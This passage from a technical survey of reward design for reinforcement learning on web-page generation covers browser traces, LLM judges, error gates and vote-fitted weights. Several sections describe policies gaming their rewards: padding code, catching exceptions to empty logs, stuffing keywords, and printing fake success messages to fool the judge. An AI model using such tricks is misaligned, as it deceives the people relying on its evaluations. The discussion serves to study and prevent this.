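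Putting every rule into one prompt raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, only from 0.78 to 0.79. Selecting the relevant skills for each case raised it to 0.92 with slightly fewer tokens. When Chen and colleagues switched off the skill that specifies evidence checkpoints, nine correct verdicts became wrong and two wrong ones became correct. Repeating the test with no change altered only two verdicts, so this skill probably has a real effect.

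The reported precision of 99.3% (136 of the 137 sites the judge flagged were faulty) is high partly because the test set has eight faulty sites for every working one. With equal numbers, the same error rates would give a precision of about 94%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the judge accepted 19 of only 20 working sites, which is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

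The test also provides little evidence of how well the judge reads error logs, because the faults are changes to the application's logic, and a filter that returns the wrong products usually throws no exception. Only 19 of the 160 faults were immediately visible, so the accuracy figures mainly show the value of operating the site and checking the result. The grader did worse on long sequences, catching 79% of the faults that took four or more steps to reach, compared with 93% of those that took one.

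### What training on the verdicts gained

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 example sites and then ran 100 steps of GRPO with each of four rewards. Every run used the same starting model, prompts and number of attempts. In the table, functional success on WebGen-Bench gives half credit for partial success, and the valid render rate is the share of the benchmark's sites that render. GPT-5.4 grades appearance from 1 to 5. The last column gives the pass rate of fixed browser tests on 250 tasks from HTMLBench, a separate benchmark.

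| Training | Functional success | Appearance | Valid render rate | HTMLBench tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 33.62% | 2.19 | 62.38% | 25.64% |
| Model operates the site | 41.96% | 3.15 | 96.04% | 33.86% |
| The same, plus appearance | 42.66% | 3.43 | 100% | 29.35% |
| Early WebGrader, plus appearance | 44.13% | 3.46 | 100% | 33.53% |
| WebGrader, plus appearance | 52.01% | 3.48 | 100% | 39.93% |

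The final grader clearly outperformed its early version on WebGen-Bench, with a gain of 5.7 percentage points averaged by site (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 9.5). The fixed HTMLBench tests also showed a gain, so the policy is unlikely to have learned only to score well with one judge. However, the interval reflects only variation between sites, and each reward seems to have had only one training run, so repeating the training could change the gap.

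Since appearance hardly changed, Chen and colleagues conclude that the gain is mainly functional. Their breakdown by type of test partly contradicts this. Success rose by 15.2 points on design tests and by 5.3 on functional tests. Design tests make up 19% of the benchmark but account for more than a third of the improvement.

The perfect render rate didn't carry over to HTMLBench either, where 212 of the final model's 250 pages rendered, compared with 213 before reinforcement learning. The higher pass rate therefore came from rendered pages that worked better.

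### The Qwen team's judge and the length of the code

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a way to collect a trace that uses less compute. A planning model reads the task and information about the page, including its accessibility tree and the keys it responds to, then writes the complete list of clicks, scrolls and key presses in one pass. A Playwright server runs the list and captures screenshots, changes to the page's elements and console output after each step. The judge sees sampled frames from the recording, the rest of the trace, the source code and a checklist for the task.

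Planning everything in advance avoids a model call before each click, and a wrong decision can't lead the planner into further wrong decisions. But the plan can't adapt. If the first click opens an unexpected dialog, the later clicks may all land on it, and the judge has to recognise that the fault is in the plan rather than the page.

The team had already built a static judge that reads screenshots and source code. Its average scores ranked eight models much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the judge model. But when comparing individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would agree about a third of the time if ties count as a third outcome. GRPO depends on these individual comparisons, so a judge that ranks models well can still be a poor reward.

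When the team used static judges as rewards, the policy wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, which raised its score without a matching gain on test tasks. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team argues that extra code brings no benefit here because the reward depends on what the page does when it runs. Chi and colleagues saw a similar difference between a reward model that scores code and one that scores a recording.

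That explanation is probably incomplete, because the interactive judge also reads the source code. Long code could still raise its scores, but the trace provides evidence when code that looks capable does nothing. The comparison also changes several things at once, so it can't show whether the recording, the page changes or the console output made the difference.

The team also used the interactive judge to select training examples. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus generated four pages for each request, and the team fine-tuned it on the pages the judge chose. Its score in an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. But this is only a comparison with the model before fine-tuning, and choosing the best of four pages with a simpler judge might also have raised the score.

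### Separating a dead button from a missed click

The judge in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* receives a different kind of log, a record of how the browser performed each action, along with screenshots from before and after. The record lists which element the click actually hit, how many elements matched the description, the coordinates and any error. The judge doesn't receive console messages.

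This record helps the judge identify what caused a failure. If a click landed next to the button, the judge labels it a coordinate miss, which is a simulator error. If the click hit the button and nothing happened, the judge labels it "action ineffective", which suggests a fault in the page. Other labels cover moves that a game's rules forbid, bad timing and uncertain cases.

The judge also scores each transition between screenshots:

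T = 0.40S + 0.25F + 0.25E + 0.10P

S is visual stability, F is the quality of the page's feedback, E is whether the simulator delivered the action correctly, and P is progress on the task. Each is scored from 0 to 100.

A dead button on a stable page gets S = 100 and E = 100 but F = 0 and P = 0, for a total of 65. A missed click could also get 65, with E = 0 and F = 100, so the label has to distinguish the two cases. The judge's instructions also conflict, because they reserve scores below 40 for valid actions that produce no understandable response, but the formula can give such an action 65.

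These weights don't directly set the training reward. A further judge reads the scores, labels and action records for the whole session and grades the page on seven dimensions. Interaction reliability and fit with the request have the largest weights, at 0.20 each. The caps for serious defects then apply, and the penalty for looking worse than the reference page is subtracted last. An evaluator fault can still lower the reward if the final judge attributes it to the page, whereas WebGrader removes tests it identifies as inconclusive.

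### WebCoder keeps the logs away from the judge

*WebCoder*, by contrast, uses build and browser evidence in its reward through the hard gate, but its judge sees only the rendered screenshot. The dimensions the judge grades include render health (whether the page appears to have rendered properly) and functionality, which it grades from visual cues without operating the page.

For newly generated sites, render health has a weight of 0.18 within the judge's score, and the judge's score has a weight of 0.4 in the reward. A drop from "excellent" to "broken" therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a page passes the gate with a crashed component, its render health grade reduces the reward only slightly, although the empty space may also lower its grades for design and content.

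The other 0.6 of the reward comes from a deterministic score. For new sites, a program searches the page for keywords and counts the items in each required section. A policy can raise this score by writing the expected words into sections that don't work.

Keeping the judge's task this narrow also makes its noise easier to measure. Repeated gradings of the same screenshot have a standard deviation of 0.074, as noted earlier, so training uses the median of three gradings, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.019. After weighting, the judge adds noise of about 0.008 to the reward, about a tenth of the 0.078 standard deviation in rewards among attempts at the same task that pass the gate.

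The reduction is surprisingly large, since the median of three would still vary by about 0.050 if the errors were independent and normally distributed. Occasional bad grades, which a median discards, might explain part of the difference. Even at 0.050, the spread between attempts would be about four times the noise, so taking three grades is a sensible precaution that takes little extra compute.

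In the *WebCoder* benchmark, a model simulating a user reads the console output, the page text and a screenshot after each round of development, then decides whether the agent may move on to the next request. This decision doesn't count toward the final score, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the console output improved the decision.

### Do the logs themselves help?

A direct test of whether the logs help would compare the same judge on the same pages with and without the console and network events. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison, and their ablations change the grader's skills but leave the log available. The judges in the other two training rewards, WebCoder's and the one for interactive HTML, receive no console log, so they can't provide the comparison either. The case for logs in WebGrader therefore rests on a plausible argument and on results for the whole trace.

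The argument for giving the judge the logs is strongest when a page could look the same whether or not something failed. If a product list is empty, the shop may have no matching products or a request may have failed, and the network log can show which. If a button should add a row to a table, the judge can compare the table before and after the click, so the log adds little. An experiment should report these two kinds of failure separately, because an average over all pages could hide a real benefit.

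Reading a trace also removes one way to cheat. If the reward includes a bonus for an error-free log, a policy can get it by wrapping faulty code in a handler that catches every exception and does nothing. The log is then empty, but the feature still doesn't work. A judge that checks the result gives no credit for the empty log. It also need not penalize a harmless React warning if the feature works, though it still might.

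The disadvantages are easier to measure. WebGrader used about 65,000 tokens per scored site, compared with about 1,700 for a call to its appearance judge. More than half of the input tokens went into preparing and writing the test scripts, so a shorter log would save only some of the tokens. Scoring a site took 64 seconds on average, though many sites can be scored in parallel. The interactive HTML reward used about 122,000 tokens per page, which cost an estimated $0.34, or roughly $1,075 for the whole training run.

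A wrong verdict can also distort the reward more than a wrong visual grade. WebGrader ran about four tests per site, so one mistaken verdict typically changes the reward by nearly 0.9 points out of 5, while an error of one full grade in appearance changes it by 0.3. Repeating each judgement and taking the majority would help with random mistakes, but not when the script failed to collect the right evidence.

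A less familiar risk is that the page's code produces part of the evidence the judge reads. The code can print "all tests passed" to the console, display a success message or set the wording of an exception. If the judge reads the source, comments can also contain claims about the code. If such text raised the reward even occasionally, GRPO would reinforce it, and most users would never see it.

WebGrader has some protection against this. It requires proof of the result, such as a changed row count or data that survives a refresh, and one of its skills stops the judge from accepting a success message in place of the requested action. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test the judge on pages written to mislead it. Passing on only browser-generated events would remove ordinary console messages, but the page would still control the text of its exceptions and the addresses it requests. A harness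 could at least label which text came from the page and which measurements the harness took, and instruct the judge to rely on the measurements when the two conflict.

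## Setting the weights from human preferences

In the rewards described so far, designers decided how much an error counts by judgement or by trying a few values. Human preferences could supply these weights instead, and researchers use them in three ways. Some survey people about which criteria they consider important. Some set the weights by hand and then check whether the scores agree with human ratings. Others have people choose between pairs of pages, and a statistical model can estimate the weights behind those choices. Only this last method measures how much visual quality people will give up to avoid an error.

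### Asking people which criteria matter

*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to weight the scores in its benchmark of 1,572 real requests for web applications. It scores each page on 24 metrics, grouped into nine perspectives such as code quality and visual quality. Participants ranked the perspectives by importance, then the metrics within each one. Liu and colleagues received 899 responses and kept the 141 that took more than two minutes.

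A Borda count turns these rankings into weights. Each participant's first choice among the nine perspectives gets 8 points, the second gets 7, and so on down to 0 for the last. The published weights for the two designers in the survey fit this scale exactly. A perspective's weight is its share of all the points. The same method then divides each perspective's weight among its metrics.

| Perspective or metric | Weight |
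|---|---|
| Functional alignment (the page does what the user asked) | 13.8% |
| Content quality | 12.1% |
| Resource validity, part of content quality | about 3.7% |
| Code quality | 12.0% |
| Console errors, part of code quality | about 2.0% |
| Visual alignment (the page looks as the user asked) | 9.7% |
| Visual quality | 9.0% |
| General visual experience, part of visual quality | about 2.4% |

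(The three approximate weights are estimates from a least-squares fit to the published scores.)

General visual experience is the metric most similar to the visual judge in a training reward, because its score comes from a multimodal model grading a screenshot. Its weight is only slightly larger than that of console errors, whereas the visual grade makes up nearly the whole reward in WebGen-R1.

These weights don't apply directly to errors or visual points, however. The benchmark first standardises each metric and then adds up the results:

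S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₄z₂₄, where z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / σ_j

Here x_j is the page's score on metric j, and μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that metric over all the pages. The 2.0% weight therefore applies to a change of one standard deviation in the console score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error lowers the console score by 20 points, and that the standard deviations are 30 points for the console score and 10 for the visual score. The error then lowers the reward by 2.0% · 20/30 = 1.33%, as much as a loss of 5.6 visual points out of 100. If models improve and the standard deviation of the console score falls to 15 while people's preferences stay the same, the same error lowers the reward as much as a loss of 11.1 visual points.

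The console score also depends on the length of the code. It starts at 100 and loses 20 points for each error per thousand lines, with a minimum of 0. With one error, a 200-line page scores 0 and a 2,000-line page scores 90. In a training reward, this formula would encourage the policy to pad its code.

The ranking loses information too. If every participant put working functions first and appearance second, the two would get weights of 22.2% and 19.4%, whether people considered functions slightly more important or ten times as important. The questionnaire also describes code quality as both freedom from bugs and good engineering practice, so participants could not rank crashes separately from untidy code.

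The 23 developers surveyed gave code quality 13.5% of the weight and visual quality 8.6%, while the two designers gave code quality 5.6% and visual quality 20.8%. Two people are too few to represent designers, but the weights clearly depend on who takes the survey. Liu and colleagues don't report testing whether the weighted total predicts which of two pages people would choose.

### Estimating the price of an error from votes

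The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is a standard way to analyse choices between pairs. It gives each page a positive strength s and assumes that people choose page a over page b with probability

P(a beats b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b)

If the strength is the exponential of the reward, s = e^R, dividing the top and bottom by e^(R_a) gives

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_a − R_b))) = σ(R_a − R_b)

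This is the logistic formula from the first section. The reward can now be a weighted sum of measurements:

R = αV − βE − γF

V is the visual score, E the number of uncaught exceptions and F the number of failed requests. The probability that a beats b becomes

σ(α(V_a − V_b) − β(E_a − E_b) − γ(F_a − F_b))

Fitting α, β and γ to the votes is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two pages.

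Each exception lowers R by β and each visual point raises it by α, so a page needs β/α extra visual points to offset one more exception.

Suppose the fit gives α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and γ = 0.2 (invented numbers), with V on a scale from 0 to 5. An exception then lowers R as much as losing 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 visual points, and a failed request lowers it as much as losing 0.25. If page a has a visual score of 4 and one exception, while page b has a score of 3 and no errors, the difference in R is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so about 40% of people would choose a. If a's visual score were 4.5, half would choose it. If a had a score of 4 and a failed request instead of an exception, about 65% would choose it.

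Only the ratios between the weights matter for training. Doubling all three weights would mean that voters choose more consistently, but it wouldn't change the trade-offs between the terms they weight. GRPO would also compute the same advantages, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward.

Fitting the weights to human preferences can give harmless errors a small penalty without anyone deciding in advance which ones are harmless. If React warnings are counted separately and voters ignore them, their weight will be close to zero.

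Estimating the exception penalty precisely takes many votes, though. If one page in twenty has an exception, only about 95 of 1,000 random pairs will include one page with an exception and one without. The standard error of β is then at best about 0.2, so even if α were known exactly, the 95% interval for the penalty would run from about 1.0 to 2.0 visual points.

Noise in the visual judge's scores also inflates the exception penalty β/α. If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in visual score differences, the fitted α is roughly a quarter too small and the penalty about a third too high, assuming exceptions are unrelated to appearance. If pages with exceptions also tend to look worse, β includes some of the effect of appearance that the noisy score misses, which raises the penalty further.

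The error penalty β covers only the harm that the visual score V misses. An exception that leaves the product list blank already lowers V, so also penalizing its full harm through β would count the same harm twice.

### A reward model trained on votes

Chi and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model without specifying the features. Their reward model, a version of Qwen-3.5-9B that outputs a single number, replaces the weighted sum and learns what people prefer directly from the evidence. Training maximizes the average of log σ(R_winner − R_loser).

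The votes came from Arena's website, where users enter a request, try sites made by two anonymous models and choose the better one. The training set has 20,160 pairs. The 6,858 test pairs are from July 2026, later than all the training pairs, so the test uses sites by newer models.

Chi and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as judges on the same pairs. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters 65.6% of the time when it read only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% when it also received a record of an agent using the site. GPT 5.6 Luna, the other judge, did not improve significantly with either addition.

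For the trained reward model, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* reports two sets of figures. The introduction gives an increase from 68.2% to 70.2% when the model also receives the interaction record. The results section gives 70.8% for the best version and 69.7% for a model that reads the full code. The gain is therefore either 2.0 or 1.1 percentage points. The two pairs of figures may refer to different amounts of code, since Chi and colleagues also trained models on just the application's main file. (The increase from 65.6% to 69.1% in the abstract is for Gemini, not the reward model.)

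A separate experiment compares all three kinds of evidence for reward models of three sizes. It covers only games, with 8,640 training pairs and 3,327 test pairs. The table shows how often each model agreed with the voters.

| Reward model | Code | Code and screenshot | Code and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| 9B | 68.6% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| 27B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 71.4% |

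The interaction record improved accuracy at every model size, but only by about 1.5 points over code alone. The gain came from the video, since adding the list of actions and the agent's reasoning to the code changed the 9B model's accuracy by only 0.03 points. In a separate test on games, without code, accuracy rose from 64.4% with only the first frame to 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26. A single screenshot evidently doesn't show everything that voters notice, at least in games.

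The main experiment may understate the benefit of interaction. About 60% of the inputs that combined the full code with an agent's recording reached the model's length limit, compared with 10% of the code-only inputs, so the recording often displaced some of the code.

Agreement of 70% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and 100% isn't realistic because people disagree about websites. Accuracy was probably below 70% during reinforcement learning, because interaction-only models agreed with voters only 67% to 68% of the time when the recordings came from random clicks instead of an agent. GRPO also compares attempts by the same policy, which are probably more alike than sites by two different models.

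None of these models has a separate weight for exceptions. The interaction record contains screenshots, actions and reasoning, but no console messages. A model that takes code or video as input may have learned that voters dislike crashes, but it doesn't measure that dislike separately.

### Why votes can't price a failed build

Chi and colleagues removed failed sites from the training data and set the rewards for such sites by hand. The formula shows why the votes couldn't determine these rewards. Suppose we subtract a penalty δB from the reward, where B is 1 if the build failed and 0 otherwise. With failed sites removed, B_a and B_b are both 0 in every pair, so δ drops out of the difference and a penalty of 0 fits the votes exactly as well as a penalty of 100.

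Adding failed sites to the data would only partly solve the problem. People would presumably choose the working site every time, and a larger penalty δ always makes those votes more probable under the model. The best fit is then an infinite δ, which acts as a hard gate when sites are ranked. Statisticians usually avoid infinite estimates by adding a term that favours small weights, but the size of δ then depends largely on how strong the designer makes that term.

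The votes may also understate how much users dislike errors that don't stop the build. Chi and colleagues excluded pairs if the user spent less than 60 seconds on the sites. Someone who sees a blank page next to a working one can vote within ten seconds, so this filter probably removed many of the clearest votes against crashes.

*WebCoderBench*, by Liu and colleagues, leaves a page out of a metric's average if the metric can't score it, because a zero would distort the standardised scores. Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, returned no performance score for 77 of GPT-4o's 1,572 pages, compared with 13 of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's. Timeouts and rendering errors are among the causes. Excluding these pages has little effect on a benchmark average, but in a training reward it would let a page that never finishes loading avoid the penalty.

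A sensible compromise is to keep a gate or fixed floor for failures that make a page unusable, and to fit weights only for faults that voters have seen on otherwise usable pages.

### Is a weighted sum the right form?

A weighted sum treats the criteria as perfect substitutes, so enough visual points can make up for any number of exceptions. With the invented weights above, a page with two exceptions and a visual score of 5 ties with an error-free page that scores 2. People might prefer the error-free page if the exceptions stop the other one from working.

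*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) tested this assumption on 75,859 peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and give an overall rating from 0 to 10. The method predicts the overall rating from the three scores. It can fit any function that never falls when one of the scores rises, and an adjustable setting pulls the function towards a weighted sum. Predictions on held-out reviews were best with this setting off and worst with a fully linear function.

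One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. If people judged web pages this way, better design would add little to the rating of a page that barely works. A hard gate is the extreme case, because better design adds nothing to the reward of a page that fails it.

Kitch and Shah found a different pattern in Tripadvisor hotel reviews. A very bad score on one aspect lowered the overall rating a lot, while raising an aspect from four stars to five added almost nothing. The flexible function they fitted reduced prediction error by only 8% to 12% compared with a weighted sum, and they suggest that a linear model may be good enough for predicting noisy ratings. Neither dataset contains web pages, so it is unclear which pattern a web reward should follow.

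A weighted sum can also give misleading weights when some combinations are rare. Kitch and Shah prove that an unbalanced sample can make one criterion look more important than a second when the two matter equally, or even when the second matters more.

In an invented web page example, people rate a page 1 if it both works and looks good, and 0 otherwise, so the two qualities matter equally. The sample has 60 pages with both qualities, 30 that work but look bad, and 10 that look good but don't work. Fitting a₁·(works) + a₂·(looks good) by least squares gives a₁ = 0.22 and a₂ = 0.67. Good looks get three times the weight of working because the sample has few attractive broken pages. A dataset that filters out broken pages could produce this bias. Adding a constant to the formula would make the two weights equal here, because the sample has no pages that lack both qualities.

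Two studies of text evaluation found that adding up separate scores works fairly well. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos et al., 2025) combined the scores of ten language-model judges, each rating answers on one criterion. The labels came from a model playing 14 personas, not from people. The table shows how much of the variation in these labels each method explained.

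| Method | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model (a separate curve for each judge) | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

Unlike the additive model, the neural network can let one score change the effect of another. The two were almost equally accurate, so interactions between the criteria seem to have mattered little here. The gap between the linear and additive models is harder to interpret because the linear regression, as described in the paper, seems to rescale the average instead of giving each judge its own weight. A true weighted sum might have done better than 0.544.

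Disagreement between the personas affected the fit more than the choice of formula did. When Sprejer and colleagues predicted the average rating of all 14 personas instead of the rating of one persona chosen at random, the additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695. A web reward fitted to individual votes would also have to account for disagreement about design.

*METAMETRICS* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2024) fitted metric weights to human ratings of summaries, translations, image captions and other text. For each task, it searched for the weights whose combined score agreed best with the ratings. A plain weighted sum did better than a version that also multiplied pairs of metrics. That result may not carry over to runtime errors, because most text metrics measure overlapping kinds of quality, whereas a crash can make every other quality of a page worthless.

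For web pages, a simple test would be to add a product term, −κVE, to the Bradley-Terry formula. If κ is positive, an exception lowers the reward more on a better-looking page. The term is worth keeping only if it improves predictions of votes not used in the fit.

A formula that predicts most votes well can still be unsafe as a reward. Few of the pages people voted on look excellent but do nothing, so the formula can score such pages wrongly with little effect on its overall accuracy. A policy trained on the formula can then learn to produce them, as CogEvol's did when it polished the opening screens of unplayable games. An interaction probe or a gate is therefore still useful even when the weights are carefully fitted.

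### Checking hand-set weights afterwards

Most designers set the weights themselves. *WebUIProof* compared the results of training with several combinations. It kept the analyser's weight at 0.1 and divided the rest between the visual score and the browser agent's tests. Giving more weight to the agent raised the share of tests that fully succeeded from about 28% to 37%, and successful builds from about 58% to 64%, but lowered the visual scores. *WebUIProof* chose 0.6 for the visual score and 0.3 for the agent as a compromise. Choosing between these outcomes still requires a judgement about what users want.

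Human ratings are often used only to test a finished metric. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models recreate animated pages from videos, compared eight automatic metrics with people's choices. Eight models each recreated 50 pages, and people compared every result with a baseline page. The Spearman correlation between the difference in a metric and the human choice ranged from 0.667 to 0.737. These correlations support each metric separately, but they don't show how to weight the metrics in a combined score.

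WebGen-R1 checks a combined reward against human judgments, but many other weights could have passed the same check. When the parts of a reward tend to rise and fall together, changing their weights barely affects the ranking of pages. In CogEvol, for example, even adding the probe and the gate hardly changed the rank correlation with human ratings.

A single search found no web page reward whose error weights were fitted to human choices or ratings, though it could easily have missed one. Chi and colleagues have already released data that would support a first attempt: 6,390 of their test pairs, with the votes and both finished sites. Researchers could open each site in a browser, count the exceptions and failed requests, add a visual score, and fit α, β and γ to the votes. The resulting weights would apply only to sites that build, and the 60-second filter would probably cause them to underestimate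 how much crashes matter.

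## The same four pages scored under each design

The systems described so far used different tasks, models and judges, so their results are weak evidence of which formula is better. The formulas are easier to compare, because each can score the same pages. The table lists the choices behind the main formulas.

| System | What triggers a zero or a floor | How other errors count | What the judge sees | Where the weights come from |
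|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLook | Invalid screenshot | Only through the judge | Request, code, three timed screenshots | No weights, since the reward is a product |
| WebVibe | Incomplete code, error while mounting, nothing visible | Failed browser checks | Screenshots and reference screenshots | Set by hand |
| WebGen-R1 | Failed static check or build | Loss of a small bonus | Request and screenshots | Set by hand after a search |
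| Interaction-as-a-Judge | Four classes of failure, each with its own floor | Only through the learned score | Recording and list of actions | Votes, with floors set by hand |
| *When Interfaces Speak* | Failures on a ladder from 0 to 0.15 | Lower grades and an accessibility multiplier | Code and a text snapshot | Set by hand, revised after audits |
| CogEvol | No control responds, blank canvas, dead game | Share of controls that don't respond | Screenshots at three sizes, code without styling | Set by hand |
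| WebGrader | No separate gate | Failed tests | Request, test contract, browser trace | Set by hand |
| WebCoderBench (benchmark only) | No gate | Errors per thousand lines | Screenshot | Survey rankings |

### Four invented pages

Suppose a user asks for a theatre's booking page and the policy writes four versions. All the pages and scores here are invented.

- Page A is plain, everything on it works, and its log is empty. Its visual score is 0.50.
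- Page B has a rich design, but a decorative font fails to load and the browser substitutes another. Its visual score is 0.90.
- Page C is also rich, but an exception during loading stops the script before it connects the "Book" button. The button looks normal and does nothing. The visual score is 0.85.
- Page D is blank. Its log is empty and its visual score is 0.

The table gives each page's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

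| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on any error | 0.50 (1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Gate on rendering only | 0.50 (−0.17) | 0.90 (0.94) | 0.85 (0.80) | 0 (−1.56) |
| Clean-log bonus of 0.02 | 0.52 (−0.15) | 0.90 (0.93) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.02 (−1.57) |
| Fitted weights | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.85 (1.23) | 0.55 (0.25) | 0 (−1.56) |
| Deductions by consequence | 0.50 (0.17) | 0.85 (1.32) | 0.45 (0.00) | 0 (−1.49) |

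A gate on any error gives a page with a missing font the same score as a blank page. The update reinforces only page A and pushes the policy away from B as strongly as from D. None of the training rewards in the first table is clearly this strict, although WebVibe's gate could be if "runtime errors" is read broadly.

The rendering gate has the opposite problem. It reinforces C almost as strongly as B, even though visitors to C can't book anything, and it slightly discourages A, which works.

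WebGen-R1's clean-log bonus of 0.1 on a five-point scale is 0.02 here. It barely changes the advantages, and the blank page earns it too.

The fitted weights are the invented ones from the previous section, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An exception lowers the reward by 0.30 and a failed request lowers it by 0.05. Page C still beats A because a single weight has to cover every kind of exception. If three quarters of exceptions were like C's and warranted a penalty of 0.40, and the rest warranted none, the correct average would be 0.30, which is too low for exceptions like C's and too high for the others.

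The last row deducts 0.05 for the font and 0.40 for the dead button. This ranks the pages B, A, C, D, which is the most sensible order. Page C's reward happens to equal the group's mean, so its advantage is zero and the update neither reinforces nor discourages it. Page A, which works, ranks above C only if the deduction for the dead button is more than 0.35.

Pages like C are common in practice. CogEvol's browser test gave a score of zero to 204 of 500 pages by Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model than CogEvol's own. In the benchmark *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores each application before model judges score it. The scores for looks and usability had a correlation of 0.85 across models, but only 0.36 across individual applications. GRPO compares individual pages, so it will often have to rank an attractive page that works badly against a plain one that works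 well.

### Would people prefer the plain page?

A seems clearly better than C for a booking page, though at least one person has chosen the other way. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared their benchmark's scores with human choices on 197 pairs of applications, using votes that six annotators had reviewed and corrected. The scores matched the human choices on 168 pairs, or 85.3%.

In 50 of the pairs, the benchmark's scores differed by at least 0.75 standardised units, and its ranking matched the person's in all but one. That pair was much like A and C. The person preferred an application that looked polished but crashed on its main path, while the benchmark gave a higher score to a plainer one that worked.

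A single vote for a page that crashed shows how a reward fitted to votes could end up with a small penalty for a serious fault. A designer who wants working pages may therefore have to overrule some of the votes. But one vote doesn't show that people generally forgive crashes. Voters may have faced the same choice in other pairs and rejected the page that crashed, but the published analysis doesn't count those cases.

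### The same log line with a different effect

Now suppose the exception on page C comes from a script that counts visitors, and the "Book" button works. The console could show the same message, such as an error about reading a property of something undefined, but the page now deserves about 0.85.

The gate on any error still gives page C 0. Deducting 0.40 for every uncaught exception still gives it 0.45 and ranks it below the plain page, which is now a mistake. The rendering gate gives it 0.85, which was wrong before but is now right, although the formula and the log are unchanged. Penalizing errors by their consequences would mean dropping the deduction, which raises C's advantage from 0 to 0.86.

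The deductions in the last row of the table therefore depend on what the error did to the page. The log doesn't contain that information, so a person or an automated check has to find it.

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generating, editing and repairing websites, distinguishes between these cases in its failure analysis. One category is blocking console errors, which are JavaScript errors that prevent a feature from working. Another is resources that fail to load, such as images, fonts and external dependencies. C's exception and B's font therefore fall into different categories, but the second category still groups a decorative font with a missing code library that could leave the page blank.

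The most direct way to find the effect is to click the button. CogEvol's probe does this, but it counts every control equally. Suppose a quarter of the reward depends on the share of working controls, as in CogEvol's formula, and the rest is the visual score. Page A then gets 0.63. If "Book" is the only one of page C's four controls that doesn't work, C gets 0.83. CogEvol's gate doesn't apply to C because the other three controls respond.

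A cap tied to the task would handle this better. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* caps scores at 20 out of 100 for pages with no meaningful working interaction and at 60 for pages with a blocked central mechanic. The first cap would put C well below A, but the second would not. The test must also allow for actions that should be rejected, since a "Book" button that does nothing until the visitor has chosen a seat is working correctly.

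Code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during a test, could provide another clue to how serious an error is. Liu, Zou and colleagues used it to guide their agent towards untested features. Even so, the agent exercised less than 70% of the functions in 15 of 360 applications by Claude Opus 5. Manual inspection found that such applications typically had faults that blocked further exploration, such as an entry page that immediately reported an error or an event handler that threw an exception. An exception in a visitor counter would probably leave coverage almost unchanged, while one that disconnects the booking process would leave a lot of code unused. No one has tested coverage as a way to set penalties, and a policy could raise coverage by leaving features out.

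### When the sandbox blocks the font

Page B's font might also load for every real visitor and fail only during training, because the sandbox has no network access. In that case, the page should get the full 0.90.

This mistake matters far more under a strict gate. Removing the false error raises B's advantage from −0.58 to 1.46 and lowers A's from 1.73 to 0.40. With the graded deduction of 0.05, removing it raises B's advantage only from 1.32 to 1.37. A small penalty limits the effect of false errors and of real but trivial ones.

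ReLook avoids the problem by using local replacement files, but CogEvol's count of error-free pages on EE-Eval may not have. That check blocked external network access, so some pages it rejected might work for ordinary visitors. The comparison between CogEvol's two models is still fair if their pages request external files equally often, but a model could also improve its count by requesting fewer external files.

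Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the sandbox blocks the font every time. The masking rule in *When Interfaces Speak* covers only temporary rendering errors. Chen and colleagues' inconclusive verdict is broader, but it depends on recognising the cause. When their browser first renders a site, it waits up to 15 seconds for network activity to stop, so a blocked request that hangs could look like a page that never loads. The program that runs the sandbox can at least record which requests it blocked and leave the resulting errors out of the reward.

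### Between a gate and a sum

A harmonic mean falls between a gate and a weighted sum. WebCompass uses one to combine the items on a checklist. If item i earns s_i of a possible m_i points, its normalised score is r_i = s_i/m_i, and the score for n items is

S = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

A low r_i makes 1/r_i large, so one bad item lowers the result much more than it would lower an ordinary average. A score of zero would reduce the whole result to zero, as a gate does, so Lei and colleagues count each zero as one point.

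Suppose the booking page has a checklist of five functions worth 10 points each. Pages A and B pass all five. Page C passes four but gets zero for the booking button, and the formula treats that zero as 1/10. Its functional score is 5/(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10) = 0.36, while an ordinary average with the original zero would be 0.80.

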